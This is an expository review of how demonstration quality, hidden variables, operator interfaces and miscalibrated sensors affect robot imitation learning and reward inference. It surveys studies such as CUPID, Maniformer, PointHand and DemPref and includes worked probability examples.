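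Some evidence does support discarding demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applied CUPID, a method that estimates how much each demonstration helps or harms the trained policy's success. On multi-human Transport, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations beat the official diffusion policy. Xu and colleagues built their own version of CUPID and found no significant gain over the full dataset on Square, but they did not try it on Transport, where mixed skill does the most damage. CUPID's selections also beat selections based on the operators' grades in three of five cases, even though they included demonstrations that people had rated as lower quality. So the least skilled operators' recordings are not necessarily the ones to discard.

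The usual argument for keeping every demonstration is that variety helps, but the evidence is mixed. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) scored subsets of robomimic and other data by how varied their paths were, and found that more varied subsets trained more successful policies, with correlations between 0.74 and 1.00. Xu and colleagues adapted the same measure and got the opposite result. Training on the 75 Square demonstrations that contributed most to variety gave a success rate of 47.0%, compared with 62.5% for a random 75.

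The studies differ in method, since Xu and colleagues left out one stage of the original procedure and gave their policies object positions instead of images. But the makeup of the selected data suggests a more general problem. Of those 75 demonstrations, 35 came from the worse operators and 16 from the better ones. With another diversity measure, based on the geometry of the whole path, the split was 51 to 2 and success fell to 41.7%. Clumsy paths tend to vary more than good ones, so a measure of variety can easily favor them. Skill can't be the only factor, though, because a different way of applying the first measure picked the same number of demonstrations from each grade and reached 58.0%.

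Shi and colleagues argue for keeping different routes in demonstrations while removing differences in speed. Their experiment supports removing differences in speed, but they did not test whether removing the variety in routes would hurt performance.

A demonstration with a missed grasp and a second try, like some from RoboCrowd's visitors, shows the robot what to do after a miss. Neither the robomimic mixtures nor Xu and colleagues' selections separate recoveries from other kinds of variety, so they can't show that recoveries made the extra data useful. A direct test would replace the recoveries in a dataset with the same amount of ordinary motion and compare policies trained on the two versions.

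Larger models might tolerate more noise, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues trained four sizes of their policy on multi-human Square. The three smaller ones, from 34 to 466 million parameters, succeeded 77% to 78% of the time, and the largest, with 686 million, reached 85%. They didn't compare sizes on the proficient operator's data, so the largest model may be better at fitting a nut onto a rod in general, not more tolerant of noise. π0.5, which is more than three times the size of that model, still copied the detours.

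The kind of noise may matter more than the size of the model. In another AgiBot experiment, the Maniformer team falsified the joint angles in 75 of 100 demonstrations to mimic badly calibrated robots. π0.5 then succeeded in 66.7% of attempts at the precise part of a test-tube task, about the same as its 63.3% with clean data. Without the 25 clean demonstrations, success fell to 26.7%. The policy could probably ignore the false joint angles because the cameras still showed where the arm was. A detour can't be corrected this way, because it is part of the actions the policy is trained to reproduce.

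Pan and colleagues tested errors in the actions themselves. They had a trained policy demonstrate Tool Hang, then added random noise and occasional delays to its control. Averaged over three network designs, flow policies trained on the degraded data succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 56% for those trained on the undisturbed data. Regression policies barely changed, at 38% and 41% respectively. The policies tolerated these errors surprisingly well, but computer-generated noise has no preferred direction and tends to average out, unlike a person's habits.

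Most of the evidence for keeping imperfect data is based only on whether the robot succeeds, and a success rate would not reveal why AgiBot's policies became slower and less direct. A project that is short of data and only needs the robot to finish the task has good reason to keep clumsy demonstrations. In a factory, where the robot repeats a task thousands of times a day and every extra second adds up, the same demonstrations could do more harm than good.

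Which demonstrations are worth keeping also depends on whether the policy will later improve by trial and error. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* points out that such training can only build on actions the policy already tries reasonably often. A second-best grasp may therefore be worth keeping even if the robot rarely needs it, though a pause before the grasp is harder to justify.

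## When the operator acts on information the robot does not record

A skilled and consistent operator can still record actions that look arbitrary, because the reason for an action may be missing from the file. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, AgiBot's Maniformer team tested this with a block that lay outside the robot's initial field of view. The robot had to pick up the block with whichever hand was nearer and put it down elsewhere. The team collected demonstrations in three ways:

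- Direct view: the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it at once with the nearer hand.
- Robot's view, no search: the operator saw the scene from the robot's viewpoint but already knew where the block was, and reached at once.
- Robot's view, with search: the operator made the robot lean over and look, found the block, and only then chose a hand.

The team trained π0.5 on each set of demonstrations and ran each policy 30 times.

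| Demonstrations | Correct hand | Pick-and-place success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct view | 50% | 33% |
| Robot's view, no search | 53% | 40% |
| Robot's view, with search | 100% | 60% |

The operators always had a good reason for their choice of hand, yet without a search in the demonstrations the policies did no better than a coin toss. Write s for what the robot records and c for the side the block is on. An operator who knows c follows a rule π_E(a | s, c). A policy that receives only s can at best learn the average of that rule over the possible values of c:

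π(a | s) = Σ P(c | s) × π_E(a | s, c)

If the first image looks the same wherever the block is, and the block is on each side equally often, then P(c | s) is ½ for each side and the policy uses each hand half the time. More demonstrations would only make the estimate of ½ more precise.

The earlier example of a gripper passing a post also had two recorded actions for one situation, but a diffusion or flow policy could solve it by picking either route. Picking either hand doesn't work here, because only one hand is right in each trial. A measure of action variance could give both datasets the same score.

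Giving the operator the robot's viewpoint did not solve the problem, because the operator was relying on memory. When the operator had to search for the block, the images showed it before a hand moved. The recording also included the lean made during the search, so the policy learned to look before reaching. This works only if the policy still has the relevant images when it chooses, so the team advises keeping as much image history as the decision requires.

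The improvement in hand choice is far too large to be due to chance. The evidence for improvement on the whole task is weaker. The policy that searched succeeded 18 times, compared with 12 for the policy that had the same viewpoint but did not search. Assuming the robot could succeed only with the correct hand, the policy that searched succeeded in 18 of the 30 trials where it chose that hand, while the policies that did not search succeeded in 12 of 16 and 10 of 15. The search probably helped the robot choose a hand but did not improve its grasp.

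Leaning over to look makes a demonstration longer and less direct, as a needless detour does. A filter that keeps the shortest demonstrations would therefore favor those without a search, which lack information the robot needs.

In another experiment, restricting the operator's view was enough on its own to improve the learned policies. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, had a well-practiced operator drive a small wheeled robot with a joystick and push boxes into a hole in the middle of an arena. The operator recorded two datasets of the same size, each about an hour of driving, one while watching the whole arena and the other while watching only the stream from the robot's own camera. Each score averages only three runs, but every policy they compared did substantially better with the camera-only data, even though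 the operator may have made poorer choices without the overview.

The result probably differed because the box-pushing operator did not already know where everything was. The operator had only the robot's camera to locate 28 boxes scattered around the arena, and so had to turn the robot to search for them, even though no one had asked for this.

### Hidden causes and misleading memories

In causal inference, the position of the block is an unobserved confounder, a hidden variable that influences both the operator's actions and their outcome. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns while the dataset contains only video. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, point to earlier proofs that imitation can fail when a hidden feature influences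 the expert and nothing else in the record reflects it. In the driving example, the video may contain enough information to imitate the driver if nearby cars also brake when somebody honks.

An object's weight can leave a trace in the recorded data. One task in *Mind the Gap* is to sort objects of 50 and 350 grams that look identical. The operators knew the weights. The policy receives no force readings, but it does receive the arm's commanded and actual positions, and the difference between them during the lift depends on the weight. This difference can indicate the weight only once the arm starts lifting, so the policy still has to guess at any earlier action that the operator based on weight.

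Giving the policy a memory so that it can work out the hidden fact as it acts can backfire, as Swamy and colleagues show. In their simplest example, one of several levers is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but after each pull it gets a signal, sometimes a false one, of whether the lever was correct. With five levers, a behavioral cloning policy can pull one at random and then keep pulling it whatever the signal, which Swamy and colleagues call latching. Even after 2,000 pulls, such a policy is right in only one episode in five.

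Latching happens because the policy treats its own past actions as the expert's. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is accurate 80% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random, and the signal is negative. Since the pull was a guess, only the signal counts as evidence, and the probability that lever 1 is correct is

0.2 / (0.2 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 6%

In the demonstrations, however, the pull was strong evidence too. The expert pulls lever 1 with a probability of 0.9 if it is correct and 0.025 if another lever is. A policy that learned from those demonstrations counts the pull as evidence, and the probability becomes

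(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.8) ≈ 69%

The policy will probably pull lever 1 again, and each further pull adds more false evidence.

The same could happen with the hidden block. In the demonstrations without a search, the left arm starts to reach only when the block is on the left. A policy with a memory would therefore tend to keep reaching with whichever hand it had picked at random.

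Swamy and colleagues also tested this on a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew. The behavioral cloning policy performed worse when given the last five steps of history. History caused no such drop with DAgger, a method in which the expert supplies the right actions for situations that the learner itself gets into. They prove that methods of this kind eventually match the expert's average performance if the learner's observations come to reveal the hidden fact and the learner can recover from its early mistakes. A robot whose camera never turns toward the block does not meet the first condition.

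Their theory assumes that the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole episode and that the expert knows it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) relaxes both assumptions. Whether the expert can observe the hidden fact matters in practice, because recording everything the operator saw can't recover an influence the operator never noticed.

### When extra information hurts

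A policy can also go wrong when the record contains both the reason for an action and something that merely accompanies it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy trained on images from inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded actions very well but fails on the road, because the light stays off until the policy brakes. Trained with the dashboard masked, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

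This work describes the opposite of observation mismatch, although Maniformer cites it as an account of that problem. The hidden block influences the operator's actions but is missing from the robot's recording, whereas the brake light is an unneeded effect of braking that the recording includes. Adding sensors could fix the first problem but worsen the second.

Ordinary validation, which checks predictions against demonstrations held back from training, can miss the brake-light problem. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from a driving simulation that compared two policies, one of which also received the car's past path. That policy predicted the recorded actions better, but it averaged 6.5 collisions when it drove, compared with 3.4 for the other. Both figures varied widely.

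One remedy is to train a single network that can ignore any combination of its inputs, then find the right combination by running the policy or asking the expert. In two simple simulated tasks, a few tens of trial runs were enough to find it. The method needs inputs that separate neatly into causes and distractions, and camera images don't separate this way without further processing.

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision in Action*, compared missing and extra views using the same demonstrations. The operator wore a VR headset and saw the scene only through a camera on a robotic neck, which followed the operator's head movements. Cameras on the robot's chest and wrists recorded at the same time. The tasks involved objects that were hard to see, such as a toy inside a bag or a cup deep in a shelf.

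Policies given the neck camera's images beat policies given the chest and wrist images by 45% in success rate. Every policy learned from the same recordings, so the operator's skill can't explain the gap. Part of the advantage came from the policy's ability to move the neck and look around an obstacle.

Adding the wrist cameras to the neck camera lowered success by 18.33% on average. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the neck camera already supplied enough information, since the operator had used nothing else. Each policy had only 10 or 20 trials per task, so the harm from the extra cameras is much less certain than the benefit of the neck camera.

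The same idea can work without a robot present. *ActiveUMI* (2025) adds a headset to handheld grippers and records the headset's pose, so the policy can learn where to point the robot's camera as well as how to move its hands.

### PointHand: changing how the robot hand looks

The operator's view of the robot also affects demonstrations, and a fuller view isn't always better. In *Communication and knowledge sharing in human–robot interaction and learning from demonstration*, Koenig, Takayama and Matarić found that watching the robot could hinder teachers, because they formed wrong ideas of how it worked and its movements distracted them.

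Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a simpler picture of the robot would help novices. Their interface, PointHand, tracks the operator's hand and uses it to drive a simulated five-fingered robot hand, which has to put a mug in a box. The robot hand can block the operator's view of the mug. PointHand can replace it on the screen with 11 small markers, called keypoints, at the fingertips and joints. The study compared three renderings:

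- the real shape of the hand
- all 11 keypoints in color
- the same 11 keypoints, with only the five on the thumb and index finger in color and the rest in gray

Colored keypoints also brightened when they came close to the mug, so they gave operators a contact cue as well as a clearer view. The study can't separate the two effects.

Eighteen novices took part, six for each rendering. Each practiced for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times, then made 100 attempts. Four experts did the same with the real shape. A nineteenth novice, who saw all the keypoints in color, had to leave after reaching the 45-minute limit on practice.

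Novices succeeded in 320 of 600 attempts with the real shape, 352 with all the keypoints in color, and 441 with only the thumb and index finger in color. Experts succeeded in 360 of 400. Coloring only the thumb and index finger also gave the lowest rating for mental demand, 55.8 out of 100, compared with 63.3 for the real shape and 80.8 for all the keypoints. With that coloring, the smoothness of the arm's path also varied less between attempts, almost as little as it did for the experts.

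Each group had only six people, so these differences could partly reflect who was in which group. Among novices who saw the real shape, individual success rates had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, more than the 20-point gap between the best and worst groups. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran no significance tests on this part of the study because the groups were too small.

They then trained two kinds of diffusion policy on each group's successful demonstrations. The point-cloud policy received a 3D scan of the scene, which always contained the real shape of the hand, along with the hand's position and joint angles. The keypoint policy received only the positions of the 11 hand keypoints and two points on the mug. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations, so groups with more successes did not get more training data. The table shows how often the policies put the mug in the box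 within 400 steps (20 seconds) and 600 steps, averaged over five random selections of demonstrations.

| Demonstrators and what they saw | Point-cloud policy, 400 steps | Keypoint policy, 400 steps | Point-cloud policy, 600 steps | Keypoint policy, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, real shape | 47.7% | 56.3% | 53.3% | 65.0% |
| Novices, all keypoints in color | 54.0% | 53.7% | 61.7% | 62.3% |
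| Novices, thumb and index finger in color | 46.3% | 57.3% | 52.3% | 65.0% |
| Experts, real shape | 62.0% | 70.0% | 65.7% | 77.0% |

At 400 steps, demonstrations from novices who saw the thumb and index finger in color worked worst of the novice sets with the point-cloud policy and best with the keypoint policy. Their lead with the keypoint policy was clear only at 200 steps, where it was 14 percentage points. It was one point at 400 steps and zero at 600. The gain from switching policies is more reliable than the ranking, because it appeared in all five selections of demonstrations.

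These results only partly fit the idea that demonstrations improve when the operator and the policy see the same thing. Novices who saw all the keypoints in color saw the same points that the keypoint policy received, yet their data gained nothing from the switch. Data from novices who saw the real shape, and never a keypoint, gained almost 9 points at 400 steps. The groups may have moved the hand in different ways that suited one policy or the other, or a few individuals may account for the difference.

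The two policies also use different network designs, and an idealized detector helped locate the keypoint policy's points on the mug. The comparison covers one hand and one task in simulation. In a follow-up on a physical robot, each point-cloud policy had ten trials. Those trained mainly on novice data succeeded five, six and seven times, in the order of the table, and these results are too close to rank the policies.

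The experts' demonstrations were the best for both policies, so skill still mattered even when the policy's inputs changed. But among the novices, the number of successful attempts did not predict which data would produce the best policy.

### One joint reading, two poses

A badly calibrated sensor can hide information too. A robot measures each joint's angle from a zero position that somebody sets during calibration. If the zero is off by b, then

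recorded angle = true angle + b

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* gives the example of two robots, one accurate and one whose joint reading is 4° too high. When both hold the joint at 30°, the accurate robot records 30° and the other records 34°. A reading of 34° therefore corresponds to a different pose on each robot.

The harm depends on how the system stores actions. If it stores the target angle, a policy trained on data from both robots sees two different targets for the same image. A policy that relies on the image and minimizes squared error would output 32°, which is wrong for both robots. A diffusion policy might output either target, but its input doesn't identify the robot it is running on. The calibration error is another hidden variable that plays the role of c in the formula for the block.

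If the system stores the change in angle instead, the error cancels:

(later angle + b) − (earlier angle + b) = later angle − earlier angle

Maniformer stored actions as changes, so the false calibration in its test-tube experiment affected only the joint angles that the policy received as input. Success fell from 66.7% to 26.7% when the training data no longer included any accurate demonstrations. With 30 trials per policy, the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

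Errors that average out over a dataset are no safer. In another version, again with no accurate demonstrations, the team used opposite offsets that summed to zero, and the policy succeeded 20% of the time. Each recording still paired its images with the wrong joint angles, and the pairings conflicted between recordings.

The team also ran a policy on a robot calibrated differently from the one used for collection, and all 30 trials failed. This is why the team recommends checking calibration before every deployment, although the result doesn't show how small an error would be safe. It also suggests that the accurate demonstrations helped in the test-tube experiment because they matched the robot in the test. In principle, recordings from a robot that reads 4° too high would suit another robot with the same error better than they would suit an accurate one.

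The quality of a demonstration therefore depends on the learner as well as the operator. A team that scores its recordings when it collects them may have to rescore them if it later removes a camera from the policy's inputs, shortens the policy's memory or moves the policy to another robot.

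## How interface errors are mistaken for goals

A policy trained by imitation repeats an interface artifact mainly in situations like those where it occurred. Reward learning can spread the artifact much more widely, because the robot pursues the inferred goal even in situations that no operator demonstrated.

Reward learning is attractive mainly because a robot can apply a learned goal in new places. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm closer to one table. A robot that has learned the reason for the push will also move closer to a second table. Learning the reason can also remove an artifact of the interface. A policy that imitates a gamepad operator reproduces the operator's staircase-shaped path, while a robot that has learned to prefer short paths goes straight. But if the robot infers the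 wrong reason, it applies that in new places too.

### A joystick and a vase

Suppose a joystick moves a gripper along only one axis at a time. The operator wants to move the gripper diagonally across a table and doesn't care about a vase that stands close to the direct line. The gripper has to go right and then forward, so its path is 1.4 times as long as the direct line and stays clear of the vase.

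The learner considers two possible goals:

- short path: reward = −length
- short path, avoiding the vase: reward = −length, and 1 point less if the path passes the vase

If the learner assumes that the operator could have chosen either path, the Boltzmann model with β = 5 gives the L-shaped path these probabilities:

short path: exp(−7) / (exp(−7) + exp(−5)) ≈ 0.12

short path, avoiding the vase: exp(−7) / (exp(−7) + exp(−10)) ≈ 0.95

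Each demonstration therefore favors the false vase goal about 8 to 1. The joystick produces the same shape every time, so three demonstrations favor that goal about 510 to 1. Even a learner that started with odds of 99 to 1 against it would end up favoring it about 5 to 1.

The error does no harm in the original scene, where the robot takes the same path as the operator. In another room, the direct path might have length 1.0 and pass a vase, while a detour has length 1.9. Under the false goal, the direct path scores −2.0 and the detour −1.9, so the robot takes the detour and travels almost twice as far as the operator would want. In a room without a vase, the robot goes straight and does better than an imitator. Reward learning would look successful if it were tested in such rooms.

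A lower β weakens the evidence from each demonstration but doesn't change its direction.

| β | Probability of the L-shaped path, short path | Probability of the L-shaped path, avoiding the vase | Odds for the false goal after one demonstration | Demonstrations needed to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 8 to 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.6 to 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.05 to 1 | 93 |

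At any β above zero, the L-shaped path has a probability above one half under the false goal and below one half under the true one. The two probabilities are equal only at β = 0, where the learner can't learn anything from demonstrations.

Correcting the list of alternatives solves the problem. If the learner is told that only L-shaped paths were possible, and all of them have the same length and clear the vase, both goals give the observed path the same probability. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the demonstration doesn't change the learner's estimate of whether the operator cares about the vase. The learner can still detect a real concern for the vase in other scenes. If one of two possible L-shaped paths passed near the vase and the operator took the other, that choice would favor the vase goal by about 2 to 1 at β = 5.

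### Random and systematic error

The parameter β allows for random error. Suppose the device can move diagonally after all, and the operator usually goes straight but sometimes slips into an L-shaped path. At β = 5, each L-shaped path favors the vase goal 8 to 1, but each straight path favors the true goal about 19 to 1. The L-shaped paths would outweigh the straight ones only if they made up more than 58% of the demonstrations.

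The one-axis joystick never produces a straight path, so the demonstrations include none to outweigh the L-shaped ones. Adding more demonstrations corrects the effect of random slips, but it makes the learner more confident in a goal inferred from a systematic error. Something similar happened in AgiBot's detour experiment, where the imitation policy copied the detours much more fully than the jerks.

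Errors from inexperience can be systematic too. A beginner who releases a SpaceMouse too late always moves the gripper past the target. If the robot's candidate goals include one that rewards going slightly past the target, these overshoots will count as evidence for it.

Estimating β together with the goal doesn't help in the joystick example. Under the vase goal, the probability of the L-shaped path approaches 1 as β rises. Under the short-path goal, it is at most one half, which it reaches when β is 0. After three demonstrations, the vase goal still leads by 8 to 1, and the operator looks like an expert who is careful around vases.

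An estimated β can also reveal that none of the candidate goals fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The learner could explain their paths by three features, including distance from the table and from the laptop, but not distance from the person. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β came out low for every candidate goal, correctly indicating that the learner could not explain the demonstrations.

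The signal failed when people started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person now happened to stay away from the laptop too, and from those the learner inferred with high confidence that people wanted to protect the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, so when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 demonstrations, the confidence was lower than for people who really were avoiding it. These differences between people's routes limited the error, but a joystick that forces everyone along the same route would remove them.

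Their experiment also includes a systematic deviation that did little harm. Asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, though the highest-scoring path drops to the tabletop at once and stays there. A single demonstration left the goal unclear, but the learner identified it correctly from the pooled demonstrations because no other goal on its list explained a gradual descent better. A systematic error therefore produces a false goal only if another goal on the list explains it better. A longer list makes this more likely, but a short one may not contain what the operator wants.

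Some recent work uses common sense to narrow the list. Learned rewards often depend on chance correlations in the training scene and fail in new scenes. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by having a language model infer the person's intent from the contrast between preferred and other behavior, then using that intent to match new situations to familiar ones. This should help when an artifact suggests an implausible goal, such as a preference for right angles. It may not help with the vase, because avoiding vases is a sensible goal.

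### What the operator could have done

A learner can infer the opposite of the true goal if it is wrong about what the person could have done. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot to carry a cup of coffee upright. The person is unskilled with the joystick and spills at least 75% of the coffee every time. The learner considers two goals, keeping the cup upright and spilling the coffee, and assumes that the person could have spilled any amount from none to all. For any β above zero, it then infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee.

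The size of the effect is easy to work out if reward rises or falls in proportion to the share spilled and the alternatives are evenly spaced. Let s be the share spilled in the demonstration and m the middle of the range that the learner thinks was possible. Then

odds for spilling = exp(2β × (s − m))

If the learner uses a range of 0 to 100%, the midpoint m is 0.5, and at β = 5 a demonstration that spills 75% favors spilling as the goal by about 12 to 1. With the range this person could actually produce, 75% to 100%, m is 0.875, and the same demonstration favors keeping the cup upright by about 3.5 to 1.

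Watching for longer is a poor way to learn what a person can do, because people who are trying to do well rarely demonstrate the worst actions available to them. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, there is at most a 29% chance that 50 demonstrations will include a flip.

The method generates alternative paths from each demonstration. It adds random disturbances to the demonstrated path and calculates where the robot arm would have gone if the person had given fewer commands or changed them less often. The person could presumably have produced any of these paths. If the actual demonstration spilled less coffee than the alternatives would have, the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

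They tested this with ten students who controlled a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task, and the researchers had built an obstacle to success into every task:

- dropping trash into a bin behind an obstacle, where the arm had to rotate but the joystick controlled only position
- stacking a marker while the system added noise to the robot's motion
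- carrying coffee upright, where moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup

A standard method, which assumed that people could have given any demonstration, learned to reproduce what the students had done, including the tilted cup. The new method came closer to the true goals on all three tasks. This is good evidence that a reward learner can mistake a device's limits for a goal, because the researchers knew both the goal and the limits. But the same students did not repeat the tasks without the limits, so the study can't show how much of the error came from the device.

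Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, seem to give the opposite advice, which is to assume that people had more options rather than fewer. They simulated people and learners in small grid worlds with patches of lava and measured how much reward the robot lost when the learner had the wrong list of the person's options. In the cases most like the joystick example, where the best path was on the learner's list but not available to the person, the average loss was 0.23 when the list included everything the person could have done and 2.06 when it left some of those options out. In one of the worst cases, the person's path was the longest on the list and crossed the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

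In the vase example, adding worse paths to the learner's list protects against inferring the opposite of the true goal, but not against inferring a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose the learner also considers a third goal, taking a long path, with reward equal to length. With only two paths on the list, the L-shaped path favors the long-path goal over the short-path goal by 7.4 to 1 at β = 5. With a third, wandering path of length 2.0 that also clears the vase, the same demonstration favors the short-path goal by 2.5 to 1. But the vase goal's lead over the short-path goal hardly changes, falling from 8.0 to 7.7. To avoid inferring a nonexistent preference, the learner has to remove from the list the better path that the operator couldn't take.

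The two pieces of advice are therefore compatible, but underestimating the operator's abilities has a drawback. If a skilled operator could have gone straight but deliberately went around the vase, a learner that considers only L-shaped paths learns nothing from the detour, and the robot may later brush past a vase the operator wanted to protect. Jonnavittula and Losey accept this drawback. They prove that, with a perfectly rational person, a learner that lists too few of the person's options can at worst learn nothing, while one that lists too many can become certain of the wrong goal.

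### Accidental corrections

Hand-guiding has the same problem on a smaller scale. Losey and colleagues studied people who push a robot arm while it works to correct its motion. The robot compares the pushed path with the planned one and adjusts the weight of each feature in proportion to how much that feature changed. Someone who pushes the arm closer to the table often accidentally tilts the cup it is holding, so the robot also adjusts the weight on the cup's angle.

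To reduce this, the researchers tried updating only the feature that had changed most. Twelve people who had never used the robot corrected its path under both rules. They had been told which goal to teach, so the true weights were known. Updating one feature at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction. When both the cup's angle and its distance from the table needed correcting, the final weights were also closer to the true ones. When only the distance needed correcting, updating one feature protected the weight for the cup's angle, but the robot learned the weight for distance less accurately.

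The rule assumes that the intended change is larger than the accidental one. This is reasonable when someone pushes the arm by hand, but with a joystick that tilts the cup whenever the arm moves, the accidental change could easily be larger.

### DemPref: demonstrations followed by questions

Another approach is to rely less on demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduces DemPref, which uses demonstrations to estimate the goal roughly and then has the person choose between possible robot motions. It represents the goal as a weight for each of several features. In the paper's main task, reaching for a target, the features were the gripper's average distance from the target, its average distance from an obstacle and its average height above the table.

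In the first stage, every combination of weights starts out equally probable, up to a fixed overall size. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and DemPref updates the probabilities by

P(weights | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D × total reward of the demonstrations)

where β_D describes how reliable the demonstrations are. Unlike the Boltzmann model described earlier, this formula has no sum over alternatives, so the method never considers what else the person could have done. If the gripper stayed far from the obstacle, the learner gives more weight to that distance, even if every sensible route would have stayed equally far away.

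In the second stage, the robot shows the person two motions and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose less informative answer would still rule out the most remaining weights. DemPref interprets the answer with the Boltzmann model, using a separate parameter, β_R. The model's list of alternatives is exactly right here because the person has just seen both motions, and the person doesn't have to answer through a control device. Palan and colleagues set β_D to 0.1 and β_R to 5, so DemPref treats answers as far more reliable than demonstrations.

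They first tested DemPref in simulation. A learner that started with one demonstration got as close to the true weights after 10 questions as a learner without one did after 30 on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing task and 20 on the reaching task.

Three demonstrations worked better than one on the landing task and, at first, on the driving task. On the reaching task, three worked worse than one but still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to give on the reaching task, so three poor ones make the learner more confident in less accurate weights. But a computer generated these demonstrations by searching for high-reward paths under the true weights, so the result can't show what happens when people struggle with a device. The missing sum over alternatives may also have played a part. Without it, even perfect demonstrations can favor the wrong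 weights, and three would do so more strongly than one.

An optional step also lets the person choose the original demonstration over both new motions, and whichever of the three they choose takes the demonstration's place in the next question. In simulation, this step helped most when the original demonstration was poor. Palan and colleagues left it out of their user study.

In the study, 15 people used a keyboard to control the gripper of a real robot arm and teach it to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a block. None had used the system before. Each person taught the robot once with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, giving five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, giving one demonstration and answering 15 questions. The order varied. The researchers chose these numbers because, in tests with a simulated person, the two methods came about equally close to the true reward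 weights. They then trained the robot in simulation with each learned reward and showed the participants how it behaved in a new scene.

Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref (p = 0.02) and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02). They did not find DemPref significantly easier, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question. Many had trouble with the keyboard.

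Many of the robots trained only on demonstrations never tried to reach the target. In several cases, the learner had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. Suppose the robot gains 1 point for each meter it moves closer to the target and loses 2 points for each meter it moves closer to the obstacle. In the training scene, reaching might bring the gripper 0.5 meters closer to the target and 0.1 meters closer to the obstacle, for a net gain of 0.3 points. If the obstacle in the new scene is nearer the robot, and the same reach brings the gripper 0.3 meters closer to it, reaching loses 0.1 points and the robot does better by staying still.

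Palan and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to a single training scene and to the choice of features, and they expect that more varied scenes and better features would have prevented it. The keyboard could also have contributed, since people who find a device hard to steer may well keep a wide distance from obstacles. The study did not compare the keyboard with another device, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. Whatever caused the failure, one demonstration followed by questions produced a more useful reward than five demonstrations.

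More varied scenes would also help with some interface artifacts. If someone moved the vase onto the L-shaped path, the joystick operator would drive past it. At β = 5, that one demonstration would favor the true goal by about 130 to 1, enough to outweigh two of the earlier demonstrations.

Asking people to choose between two motions has weaknesses too. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out that each choice gives at most one bit of information, and that the most informative question in theory may be impossible to answer. Few people could say whether they would rather merge into traffic at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, so their answers would be close to random, which is the kind of error that β handles well. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is the most efficient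 order.

Demonstrations can misrepresent people's goals even when the control device is perfect. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, a learner that correctly inferred the goal behind their driving would still produce a car that drove more aggressively than they wanted.

### Why behavior alone can't settle the goal

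These methods all rely on assumptions about how people's behavior relates to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behavior. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. If the person's behavior is π, then

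p(R) = π

A learner that observes only the operator's policy π has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. Any reward function fits any behavior, because one possible planner produces that behavior whatever the reward. Even a complete description of what the operator would do in every situation would not rule out any goal.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some useless explanations are among the simplest:

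- The person has no goal, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person's only goal is to do exactly what they do, and they pursue it perfectly.
- The person's only goal is to avoid doing exactly what they do, and they always choose the worst action.

Some useless explanations of a person's behavior require little more than a description of that behavior. Reversing both the goal and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. A preference for simplicity therefore can't even distinguish a person who competently pursues a goal from one who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic explanation is more complex than the useless ones because it has to describe many particular biases, but they don't prove this.

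The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that in physics, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice. Goals are different because a robot acts on them. The short-path and vase goals can both explain every path the joystick operator takes, but they send the robot along different routes in the next room.

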